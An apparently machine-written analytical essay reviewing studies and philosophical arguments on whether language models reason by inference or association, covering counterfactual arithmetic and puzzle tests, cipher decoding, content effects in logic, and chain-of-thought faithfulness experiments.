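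The altered tasks may be harder, since base 11 has an extra digit to learn and sums in base 9 are longer on average. But difficulty can't easily explain why all four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, because base 16 has six extra digits and base 11 has only one. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so the models had probably seen them more often.

As the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy also fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases. Wu and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, but the evidence here is less clear. GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised every sum of two four-digit numbers, and a well-practised procedure for base 10 would also lose accuracy more slowly than an unpractised one for base 9. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between the bases but did not close it.

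### New numbers in old problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems whose answers models may have seen in training. They produced 50 versions of each problem with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. They also made versions with two extra clauses that affect the answer, and versions with one extra clause that does not. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. The last, o1-preview, was one of the first models OpenAI trained specifically to reason at length before answering.

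| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models did somewhat worse with new names and numbers, and the numbers mattered more than the names. Harder arithmetic is probably not the main reason. Some of the new answers were longer, but the two models the researchers checked could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly.

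Chance is a more serious problem. The original score comes from only 100 problems, and a model that gets 80% right in the long run would score between about 72% and 88% on most sets of that size. Ivanova and colleagues consider a different test more suitable because it allows for chance in both scores, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant by that test. Most models' scores dropped, but this is only weak evidence against chance, since all the models answered the same 100 original problems.

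Mirzadeh and colleagues also consider it revealing that a model's score varied from one set of new problems to the next, but occasional slips would produce at least as much variation as they found in Gemma2-9b-it. If a solver has an 80% chance of getting any problem right, whatever the names and numbers, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 4 points. Gemma2-9b-it's scores had a standard deviation of 3 points.

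The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama3-8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Several models did no better when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

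Some of these clauses are ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The price difference is $60, but o1-preview left out the donated items and answered $39. A person who assumes that questions mention only what matters might do the same. Another of its mistakes is harder to explain this way. The problem asks what Liam should pay now and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

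In both cases the model set up the wrong calculation but did the arithmetic correctly, so these failures are not evidence that it lacks a general procedure for multiplying or subtracting.

### Familiar puzzles with different answers

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made the familiar answer wrong, as in the altered surgeon riddle. Seventeen people collected simple puzzles in Chinese, mostly brain teasers and children's reasoning problems, and changed a few words in each so that it needed a completely different solution. In one original puzzle, two cars set off towards each other from cities 300 kilometres apart, at 60 and 70 kilometres per hour, and meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

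The researchers tested models on 158 such pairs, five times each, and GPT-4o graded the answers. To check whether the models were treating the changes as typing errors, they then added an instruction that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
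| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |

The instruction helped most models, so some had probably been correcting what they took to be mistakes. But across all models, the average gap fell only from 52 points to 47. The gap is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose original puzzles that leading models could already solve and did not select the altered ones that way, but this is very unlikely to account for 50 points.

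The models did worst on the 32 altered problems that have no solution. Without help, no model scored above 15% on these. GPT-4.5's score rose from 13% to 58% when given the instruction and one other unsolvable problem as an example, while DeepSeek-R1's only rose from 3% to 11%. GPT-4.5 evidently had some ability to recognise unsolvable problems but rarely used it without help.

A wrong answer can also combine recall with calculation, so "recitation" is too simple a description of what goes wrong. A model that divides 300 by 130 when the cars are driving apart may have recalled only that problems about two cars are solved this way, then used a general method of division to get the answer. In Shea's terms, the step from the story to the method would be content-specific, and the calculation would be non-content-specific. Yan and colleagues' test is good at exposing the first step but provides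 little evidence about the second, which Wu and colleagues' base-9 sums test directly.

### Likely and unlikely answers

Researchers can also keep the rule the same and change only how probable the right answer is as text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 sentences in a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Decoding works on one letter at a time, so improbable sentences should be no harder than probable ones. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the probable sentences but only 13% of the improbable ones. When it had to put reversed sentences back in order, the figures were 97% and 53%.

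The researchers then changed single words to see which mistakes GPT-4 would make. One sentence decoded to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 wrote "own". On sentences like this, it produced the more probable word more often than the right one. With a rarer cipher that shifts letters ten places, its answers were sometimes unrelated to the text, and one was the opening of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" soliloquy.

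McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which combines how well an answer fits the input with how probable the answer was to begin with:

P(answer given the cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text given the answer) × P(answer)

A model can have a procedure for decoding and still give the familiar word, because the procedure isn't accurate enough to outweigh that word's higher probability in the phrase. To use invented numbers, if unreliable decoding favours "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1, but English favours "own" by 1,000 to 1 after "a bridge of their", the combined odds should favour "own" by 50 to 1. If the decoding were reliable enough to favour "owl" by 100,000 to 1, the model would write "owl".

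A model would almost never guess a whole improbable sentence, so GPT-4's 13% accuracy on such sentences is good evidence that it could decode letters to some extent. The gap between that and its 51% accuracy on probable sentences is equally good evidence that it was not only decoding.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests with o1-preview. It still decoded only 47% of the least probable sentences, compared with 92% of the most probable. But it was much better than earlier models at rare versions of common tasks. GPT-4 had sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse order, whereas o1-preview did about equally well at both. When the researchers made the task harder by choosing words that all began with "i", o1-preview did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

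Scoring answers only as right or wrong can also miss a difference in how much reasoning a model used. The model was almost perfect at forming acronyms from the first letters of words (100%) and from the second letters (99.9%), but it used far more hidden reasoning tokens for the second letters.

### Beliefs and logic

Human reasoning depends on content too. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", though the same reasoning would prove that cats are flowers, since cats also need water. Because the conclusion about roses is true, it's easy to overlook that it doesn't follow from the premises.

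The best-known example is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. People have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D, it has a 3". The right choice is D and 7, because only a D paired with something other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D, often with the 3. But if the rule is that anyone who drinks beer must be over 18, people readily check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, which is logically the same choice.

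In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) compared people and language models on the Wason task, syllogisms such as the one about flowers, and natural language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another). Both groups were generally more accurate when the content supported the logical answer. But on the Wason task, people did much worse than large models and made different mistakes.

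Wu and colleagues found something similar with longer arguments. They had each model label the premises and conclusions as true or false, then used those labels to predict when it would misjudge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The models did better when they had labeled more of the premises true. They also did better when a conclusion they had labeled true did follow, or one they had labeled false did not.

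The 2026 results for smaller models are mixed. Nonsense words hardly affected the models that Kean and Boix-Adsera tested, but believable conclusions misled those that Maraia and colleagues tested. The two studies used different kinds of argument, so we can't conclude from them whether content effects have disappeared or will persist.

People's inferences are also sensitive to content, so this sensitivity alone does not rule out inference. But we have other evidence that people make inferences, such as Handley and colleagues' experiments and the fact that people can often see their mistake when someone points it out. Similar errors in a language model do not establish similar abilities, because the model learned from text that people wrote and could have picked up their biases without their logic. To treat the two cases alike, we would need independent evidence that the model has a rule which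 its expectations sometimes override.

### Counting cities and chemicals

An argument involves several steps, and content could interfere with any of them. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, chose a simpler task, which was to count the items in a list. Each list contained only one kind of item, with no duplicates and a clear mark between items. There were six kinds: addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers and emojis. The researchers measured the difference between a model's accuracy on its best kind and on its worst:

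semantic gap = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

Accuracy varied depending on what the model counted, with a gap of about 41 points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The reported variation of over 40% is therefore true only of o3.

The smaller gaps may be due to chance. The published figures are all close to multiples of 1/80, which suggests that each model counted 80 lists of each kind. If a model had a 50% chance of counting each list correctly, its accuracy on 80 lists would have a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points. Chance alone would then produce an average gap of about 14 points between the best and worst of six kinds. Chance could therefore explain DeepSeek-V3's result but not o3's.

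o3's gap stayed the same when the researchers told it which mark separated the items and when they put tags around each item, which makes it less likely that o3 merely had trouble finding the items. When the researchers gave every list the same number of tokens, the gap exceeded 25 points for all four models. This result is harder to interpret because lists of short items then contained more items than lists of long ones, and the extra items may have made those lists harder to count.

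Letting the models use a Python program raised their accuracy but, surprisingly, also widened the gap between cities and chemicals. A program given the correct list counts both equally well, so the difference must come from what a model does before or after the program runs, such as copying the list or deciding whether to use the program.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that language models only approximate algorithms rather than implementing them, and that the approximation depends on what the models are counting. For o3, the result is strong evidence that the process as a whole depends on content, but part of the process could still be independent of it. For example, o3 could have a general procedure for adding one at each item and still get a wrong total if it sometimes lost its place in a list of chemicals. Similarly, a person might count faces more reliably than telephone numbers,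 but we wouldn't conclude from this that they used a different method of counting for each.

### What passing and failing are evidence for

A result supports one explanation over another if the first makes that result more probable. The table gives invented probabilities of passing and failing an altered problem for four kinds of model.

| What the model has | Chance of passing | Chance of failing |
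|---|---|---|
| Stored answers to the original problems | 5% | 95% |
| Practice on many altered versions | 90% | 10% |
| A general rule that works without interference | 95% | 5% |
| A general rule that familiar answers often override | 30% | 70% |

With these numbers, a model with a freely working rule is 19 times as likely to pass as one with stored answers, but only about 1.06 times as likely as one that has practised on altered versions. A failure is strong evidence against a freely working rule, but a model with stored answers is only about 1.4 times as likely to fail as a model whose rule is overridden. More problems of the same kind would help to distinguish these last two, since the model with the overridden rule should sometimes succeed. They would help much less to distinguish a general rule from practice on altered versions.

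A pass is therefore better evidence of inference when the model could not have seen the change in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues and Yan and colleagues have both published their problems, so developers can train later models on them. Wu and colleagues point out that even their unusual conditions may have appeared in training data, since some people draw houses upside down or retune guitars. A high score on one of these tests would be weaker evidence from a newer model than it was when the test first came out. Researchers can make prior exposure less likely by using nonsense words, new combinations of changes, or problems they keep private.

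Training a model on one kind of altered problem does not always help it with other kinds. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause. It became slightly better at other problems with one extra clause but worse at those with two. If they had tested it only on the first kind, they could have mistaken this narrow improvement for a general one.

When a model fails, its mistakes are more informative than its score. If it had a general rule but applied it unreliably, we would expect scattered errors. An answer of "mother" to the altered surgeon riddle, or "own" where the cipher decodes to "owl", suggests that a more familiar answer replaced the correct one. Researchers can then try to reduce the influence of familiarity, for example by telling the model to read literally. If its accuracy recovers, as GPT-4.5's partly did on unsolvable problems, the earlier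 failure was at least partly what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a performance error. If accuracy does not recover, the model may still have the rule, but there is less reason to think so.

If a model fails widely on altered problems that it understands and that are as hard as the familiar ones, researchers can conclude that its answers to the familiar problems depend at least partly on the feature they changed. Its score on the familiar problems therefore overstates how well it will do on others that need the same rule. This is true whether the model lacks the rule or has it but gives familiar answers instead of applying it.

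If a model passes tests across a wide range of new contents, it will probably handle further cases of the same kind. Such a result also rules out the possibility that the model used a list of stored answers. But it doesn't show that the model made an inference in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense, because a model can count, or add in base 9, by a general procedure that isn't a rule of logic.

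## Can a system built from learned token steps still reason?

Even a model that handles new contents well may make no inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that language models, if they think at all, probably think only by association, without making inferences. They don't try to establish that the models think, and they assume without argument that a thinking model would have mental states about the world. Someone who denies that language models have mental states can therefore accept this conditional claim, but will learn nothing from it about how the models work.

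### A test borrowed from conditioning

The argument has two premises:

1. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition, and reasons cannot, the transition is probably associative.
2. Only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a language model's transitions, and reasons cannot.

The first premise is a test for association that applies to machines what psychologists say about a person's nausea at the smell of lutefisk. The word "directly" excludes cruder interventions, such as removing part of a brain, which would stop inferences as well as associations.

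This test doesn't require knowing what a model's internal states are like, so the argument doesn't depend on whether transformers bind variables. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that they don't, which would count against inference on the rule-based account. But the small network that followed chains of assignments, and the binding IDs in larger models, are evidence that some do.

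To support the second premise, Gottlieb and colleagues consider four ways of changing what a trained model does. One is to train it on more text. They regard this as extinction, because their toy model stops producing "furiously" after "sleep" once it has trained on enough text in which "sleep" appears without "furiously".

Another way is to fine-tune the model on people's ratings. A model that has learned from internet forums may tell users "that's a stupid question". If raters give such replies low scores, training adjusts the weights until the model stops producing them. Gottlieb and colleagues call this counterconditioning, because the low score attaches a negative value to the reply, much as a shock collar attaches one to a dog's attempts to leave the yard. On their definition, a negative value is whatever discourages behaviour, so the model doesn't have to feel anything.

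Developers can also change a setting such as the temperature. At a higher temperature, a model that always answers "France" when asked where Paris is will sometimes phrase the answer differently. Changing the temperature is neither conditioning nor giving a reason, but Gottlieb and colleagues set it aside as indirect because it has no particular connection with the step from Paris to France. They compare it to attaching electrodes to someone's brain so that thoughts of food interrupt her whenever she does mathematics. The electrodes would disrupt her thinking whether she had been inferring or associating, so the disruption isn't evidence of either. Gottlieb and colleagues are right to exclude temperature, because it rescales the scores for possible next tokens only after the network has computed them.

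That leaves conversation, which looks much more like giving reasons.

### Can a user give a model a reason?

If a model says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, a user can point out that Baltimore is not in Texas, and the model may well correct itself. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that the user has given a good reason to change the answer, but they deny that the model changes it *for* that reason. Similarly, health is a good reason to eat vegetables, but a person who eats them only to please her parents is not eating them for that reason.

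Gottlieb and colleagues argue that someone who acts for a reason must believe it. Beliefs are lasting states, so a model's beliefs, if it has any, are presumably in its weights. A conversation does not change the weights, so the model cannot acquire a belief from what the user writes. Philosophers disagree about whether the reason someone acts for is a belief, a proposition or a fact, but Gottlieb and colleagues say this makes no difference, because on each view the person must at least believe the relevant proposition.

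They also consider a less demanding idea, that a conversation might influence a model rationally by directing its attention. They draw on the philosopher Susanna Siegel, who holds that we can criticise a person's attention as irrational only when an inference controls it. For example, an employer's prejudiced conclusion might lead him to notice only certain parts of a CV. To apply this standard to a model, we would first need to know whether it makes inferences, which is the original question.

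### Thinking badly and not thinking

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that thinkers are by nature rational, and that ChatGPT would not be rational if it thought, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. They conclude that ChatGPT doesn't think. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, the worry about evidence is that a language model's premises would be about words. The fact that "Paris" often occurs near "France" is about two words, and Stoljar and Zhang do not think such facts support conclusions about cities and countries.

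Gottlieb and colleagues deny that thinkers have to be rational. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference wrong still accepts that the pupil made one, and anyone who makes even bad inferences is thinking. This reply works for occasional mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang have in mind a system that never responds correctly to its evidence. Such a system may not be thinking, just as a person whose every move breaks the rules may not be playing chess.

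The two papers also differ about what follows if a model is not rational. Stoljar and Zhang hold that it is not a thinker, while Gottlieb and colleagues think it could still have thoughts that lead to one another by association, as "salt" leads to "pepper". Such a mind would be arational, because it would make no inferences to judge as good or bad.

### Changing a rule and changing a premise

In the objections that follow, ideas without a named source do not come from published work. One problem is the word "only" in the second premise. Gottlieb and colleagues concede that what models do with examples in a prompt does not look much like associative learning. If a conversation can change a model's transitions in some way that is neither conditioning nor giving reasons, the second premise is false. They therefore need to say that a conversation doesn't really change the transitions, and they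 do consider talk of change forced when the weights are frozen. They have a point, because a model with fixed weights computes the same function from texts to next tokens before and after the user's remark, and the remark only changes the text it is given.

But giving reasons to a person works in much the same way. When the victim of the banana prank learns that bananas are really red, she stops concluding that the one in her bag is yellow. She has given up a premise but kept the rule she applied to it. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, nobody could argue her out of the rule, since even a logician who rejects modus ponens may go on following it. Human inferences will therefore also fail the test if it requires reasons to change the rule. If reasons only have to change the premises, a conversation with a language model might pass.

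The test also seems to give the wrong result for procedures that a network has learned in training. Only further training would directly change how Nanda and colleagues' network adds numbers, yet the network adds every pair in the same way. This is not a strict counterexample, because Gottlieb and colleagues say only that such a transition is "probably" associative, and modular addition is not a logical inference. But if a network had learned modus ponens in training, developers could remove it only by more training, and the test would count it as an association. How a network gains or loses a procedure is therefore poor evidence of what kind of procedure it is.

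### Does the argument count against people?

Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish a mental process from the material that carries it out. Their argument concerns how an intervention affects a particular transition, not whether it alters connections. They use this distinction to answer the objection that if every change to a model's weights is conditioning, everything a person learns from a book must be conditioning too, because human learning changes the connections between brain cells.

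But if the physical change doesn't matter, we need to look at what a training text teaches. Gottlieb and colleagues classify all continued training together. Their example is training that stops one word from following another, but training on an article that refutes a claim could have quite different effects.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans's experiments on two-hop questions suggest how to tell inference from association. Their models learned two facts from separate documents and could combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. If researchers trained such a model on a new version of one fact, and its conclusion changed to match even though no training text stated the new conclusion, the training would have changed a premise. Calling this extinction would be odd, because the training would not have presented the old question without its old answer.

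Comparison with people suggests that responding to reasons doesn't require a change in long-term memory. Gottlieb and colleagues count both passing judgements and lasting beliefs as thoughts. A person can keep a new fact in mind for a few seconds, draw a conclusion from it and then forget it. Even someone with severe amnesia can often follow a short argument that she will not remember ten minutes later, and we would not say that she was unable to respond to reasons.

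Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, compare learning in a network's weights to gradual changes in synapses, and learning from the text it is given to the activity that supports working memory. The comparison is related to the work of Gottlieb and colleagues but was not made in reply to it. If the comparison is fair, the text and the activations it produces could hold a temporary judgement, while the weights hold lasting beliefs.

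Another problem with the Baltimore example is that a model trained on enough text about the United States probably already encodes in its weights that Baltimore is in Maryland. If that counts as a belief, the user only reminded the model of it, and no new belief was necessary.

None of this shows that the model accepts what the user tells it, since a model writing a story in which Baltimore is in Texas will also carry that information forward and use it consistently. To treat a state as a judgement, we would want evidence that the model distinguishes what it takes to be true from what it is only supposing.

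### What fitting a line shows

Gottlieb and colleagues illustrate in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, with a small numerical problem. The prompt says that x = 1 gives y = 3, x = 2 gives 5 and x = 3 gives 7, and asks about x = 4. The model answers 9. One way to do this is by linear regression, which finds the straight line closest to the examples. The average x is 2 and the average y is 5, so

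slope = [(1 − 2)(3 − 5) + (2 − 2)(5 − 5) + (3 − 2)(7 − 5)] / [(1 − 2)² + (2 − 2)² + (3 − 2)²] = 4/2 = 2

The line must also pass through the averages, which gives y = 2x + 1.

The answer 9 is weak evidence that a model did anything like this, because 3, 5, 7, 9 is a familiar sequence and adding 2 to the last answer also gives 9. Asking about x = 10 would be a better test, since the line gives 21 but these shortcuts still give 9. A less familiar line would be better still, such as y = 17x − 4, which gives 13, 30 and 47 for the examples and 166 for x = 10.

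If a model could do this for lines in general, the ability would be hard to explain as a set of stored links between numbers. The weights would contain a procedure for using examples, and the slope would depend on the text, so the model could fit different lines in different conversations without any change to its weights. In Shea's terms, the procedure would be non-content-specific.

It would not be a deduction, though, because the examples don't guarantee the answer. The formula

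y = 2x + 1 + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

also fits all three examples but gives 15 for x = 4. It would be inference in the statistical sense, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account hardly covers. In-context learning is therefore better evidence against the claim that models only associate than it is evidence that they make logical inferences.

### Is the logic only in the data?

Højer argues against reasoning in language models without relying on conditioning. He describes a model as a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state, here the text that fits into the model's context. He then asks what it would mean for such a process to respect logic, and gives two conditions. One is that rewording the text in a way that preserves its logic should hardly change the probabilities. The other is that a valid conclusion should be very probable given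 its premises:

distance between the probabilities before and after rewording ≤ ε

p(conclusion given premises) ≥ 1 − δ

For a perfect reasoner, both ε and δ would be zero. Suppose "dax" and "blicket" are the only candidates in the blicket example, and a model gives "dax" a probability of 95% with the premises in their original order and 88% with the order swapped. Then ε must be at least 0.07 and δ at least 0.12 to cover both cases.

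A model is trained only to predict its data, so nothing in training requires ε or δ to be small. Højer argues that a model that appears to follow a rule of logic is reproducing a regularity in its training text, with no guarantee of consistency. He concludes that what people call reasoning in these models is no different from statistical inference.

He is right that there is no guarantee, but a network can acquire a rule without one. Nanda and colleagues' network learned a general method of addition even though nothing in its training required it. People have no guarantee of consistency either, and we still think they reason. Describing the model as a Markov process doesn't help much, because an ordinary computer with a finite memory also moves to a next state that depends only on its current state, even when it is running a program that proves theorems. Gottlieb and colleagues also doubt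 that language models infer, but they explicitly avoid arguing that a model lacks an ability because it "merely" predicts tokens.

Højer's measures show why long arguments are difficult. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, a chain of 100 steps has only about a 37% chance of being entirely correct (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. A model that regularly gets long arguments right must therefore either make very few mistakes or correct some of them along the way.

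### Text as a working memory

A chain of thought gives a model a record that it can write and read. Each intermediate result is added to the text, where attention can retrieve it at later positions. This meets much of Gallistel and King's demand for a readable memory, although the weights stay fixed. A chain of thought also lets the model take more steps in sequence. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, but each new token starts another pass, which can build on what the model has already written. Højer accepts Merrill and Sabharwal's mathematical result that these extra steps make a model more expressive, meaning it can do computations it couldn't do in one pass.

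An example from Russin and colleagues shows how one procedure can handle a longer argument. Suppose a text states that Max is taller than Owen, that Leo is taller than Max and that Owen is taller than Zoe, and then asks whether Leo is taller than Zoe. From the facts about Leo and Max, and Max and Owen, a model can write that Leo is taller than Owen. It can then combine this sentence with the fact about Owen and Zoe. Both steps have the same form:

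if x is taller than y, and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z

This step works the same way whatever the names are. Eleven people can stand in 39,916,800 different orders of height, but a model that can reliably find the next relevant fact and apply the step could answer questions about any of them without learning each order separately.

On the rule-based account, whether a learned step counts as reasoning depends largely on how general it is. The same pattern is valid for "older than" and "heavier than", so a model might have one rule for all comparisons, which would be close to a rule about form. Or it might have a separate routine for height, like the fixed routine from rain to wet streets. The pattern fails for "mother of", since a mother's mother is a grandmother.

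This shows only that a system of token steps could reason. Whether the steps that models write work this way is an empirical question.

### Shifting letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested written reasoning steps on short strings of letters, using tasks simple enough to control completely. There were two operations: "replace" changes each letter to the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate result. For "replace, shift", ABCD becomes NOPQ and then OPQN.

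The researchers trained models from scratch on some combinations and tested them on others. The models got the whole chain right every time on combinations from training. The table shows their results on new combinations.

| Combinations in training | New combination | Intermediate result correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except "shift, shift" | Shift, shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except "replace, replace" | Replace, replace | 100% | 0.01% |
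| Replace, shift | Shift, replace | 0% | 100% |
| Shift, replace | Replace, shift | 0% | 100% |

The strange results in the last two rows are possible because the order of the two operations doesn't affect the final answer. "Shift, replace" takes ABCD to BCDA and then to OPQN, the same result as "replace, shift". The models apparently followed the order they had learned instead of the order in the question, and still got the right answer. This is a good reason not to judge a chain of thought only by its conclusion.

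Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to give the result the usual length. Models trained on problems with one number of steps failed on problems with another. Even an extra meaningless token in the question reduced accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" once a problem differs from the training data.

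The results for "shift, shift" are weaker evidence than they look. In training, "replace" always followed "shift", so a model that learned to replace after every shift would fit the data perfectly. Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies also rarely learned to use roles when trained on only two rules. Training on only two operations does little to make a model learn a general way of combining them. The models learned "shift, shift" quickly when only about 15 examples of it were added per 100,000 training items. They may already have had both operations and only needed to learn that the new combination was possible.

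Zhao and colleagues also support their conclusion with a theorem:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term for the size of the sample

The theorem sets an upper limit on the error using B, the largest possible error on any item, and Δ, which measures how much the test questions differ from the training questions, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). When Δ is 1, the limit is at least 2B, which rules nothing out because the error can never exceed B. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, none of the test pairs occurred in training, so Δ was 1, yet the network eventually got almost all of them right. The theorem is therefore consistent with models failing on unfamiliar questions, but it does not predict that they will.

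In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke argues that the experiment's letter-shifting task is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or go back after a wrong turn. Reasoning models write things like "wait, what if we tried", which a model that writes only strings of letters cannot do. He adds that a network with about 600,000 weights is too small to support conclusions about large ones, and that the researchers did not compare it with people, who also struggle outside their own fields.

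The objection about size is now much weaker. In the current version of the study, the researchers trained models with up to 3 billion weights from scratch and fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen with 8 and 14 billion weights on the same tasks, and all of these showed similar trends. Goedecke's point about language still stands, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their letter strings may not capture the richness of ordinary text.

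The study also gained attention for an example about leap years. A Gemini model correctly reasoned that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal year. The Decoder asked newer models the same question for its article *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, and GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly. One question is weak evidence either way, especially once it has been published.

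### When written steps overrule what a model has learned

Russin and colleagues tested written steps in full-sized language models and in people. They distinguish two ways of comparing things. People know that windmills are larger than toasters without working it out, perhaps because they have learned roughly where each belongs on a scale of size. But to compare Leo with Zoe, people have to combine facts they have just read.

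The two methods should lead to different patterns of mistakes. Items far apart on a learned scale are easier to distinguish, but in step-by-step reasoning a greater distance means more steps and so more chances to go wrong. The table shows this with invented numbers, assuming that each learned position is off by about one place and that each reasoning step succeeds 95% of the time.

| Distance between the items | Comparing learned positions | Reasoning step by step |
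|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 95% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% |
| 6 | Over 99.9% | 74% |

Both patterns appeared in an experiment with 40 people. They learned how an alien ranked seven pictures, and were later more accurate on pairs that were further apart in that ranking. When the pictures were new and the necessary comparisons were on the screen, they were less accurate and slower on pairs that were further apart.

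Language models behaved similarly. The researchers asked them about familiar orderings, such as countries by population, and about new ones, such as people's names in an arbitrary order of height. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between the two items for familiar orderings and fell for new ones. When models wrote out their reasoning, 18 of 19 used more tokens for new orderings than for familiar ones, and more for distant pairs than for close ones. We would expect this if they were working through the comparisons one at a time.

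The researchers then made the two methods conflict. They gave 22 models lists of comparisons that reversed a real ordering, for example by putting small US states above large ones in population, and told them to use only those comparisons. They used five kinds of real-world ordering, which gave 110 combinations of model and ordering. When models answered immediately, they did better with true comparisons than with reversed ones in 81 of the 110. When they wrote out steps first, their accuracy on the reversed comparisons increased in 98 of the 110. This shows that written steps usually made the models rely more on the text and less on what they had learned before, though an increase in accuracy does not mean a full recovery.

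In the lutefisk test, the immediate answers behaved somewhat like associations, because they still reflected the learned order even when the models had been told to ignore it. The answers after written steps behaved more like conclusions, because they changed to fit the premises. The weights were the same in both cases. Gottlieb and colleagues could still deny that the models believed the premises, but they chose a test of behaviour partly to avoid having to settle what goes on inside a model.

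Russin and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-32B uses different parts of its network to answer from memory and to answer after written reasoning. First they erased the direction in its activations that represented a state's place in the population ranking. This made the model worse at answering from memory but did not impair its answers after written reasoning. Then they switched off 32 of its 4,096 attention heads, chosen because they attended most to the relevant comparisons during reasoning. This reduced accuracy after reasoning but hardly affected answers from memory. So the model's written reasoning did more than retrieve the same stored ranking.

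The researchers also trained small transformers on 100 orderings of the same items. Networks trained mostly on a few orderings memorized them and did badly on new ones. Networks trained equally often on many orderings became better at working from the text. Over a broad range between these extremes, the same network did both well. But these networks had been trained to follow a particular step-by-step method, so their success shows that a transformer can carry out such a method, not that it would discover one without that training.

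### Steps that come after the answer

Even if some written steps are necessary, others may have no effect on the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured this by cutting a chain of thought short after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. They tested three models on problems in mathematics, logic and science, and recorded each model's confidence at each cut.

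Confidence usually rose suddenly. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise after any one sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence that produces this jump the commitment boundary. After it, the model kept writing, often expressing doubt or checking its work, but the answer it would give hardly changed. Gemma-4 often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

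The researchers also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics, adding or subtracting up to 5. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier numbers clearly mattered more. Højer cites work by Stechly and colleagues in which even nonsensical chains of thought improved performance on some tasks, so an improvement from written steps does not prove that the model uses their content. Here, however, changing the content often changed the answer.

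However, the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. When Scalena and colleagues altered the later numbers, the model could still read the intact earlier ones, but when they altered the earlier numbers, they removed everything after the boundary. Altering half of the numbers in the later text still changed the answer 28% of the time.

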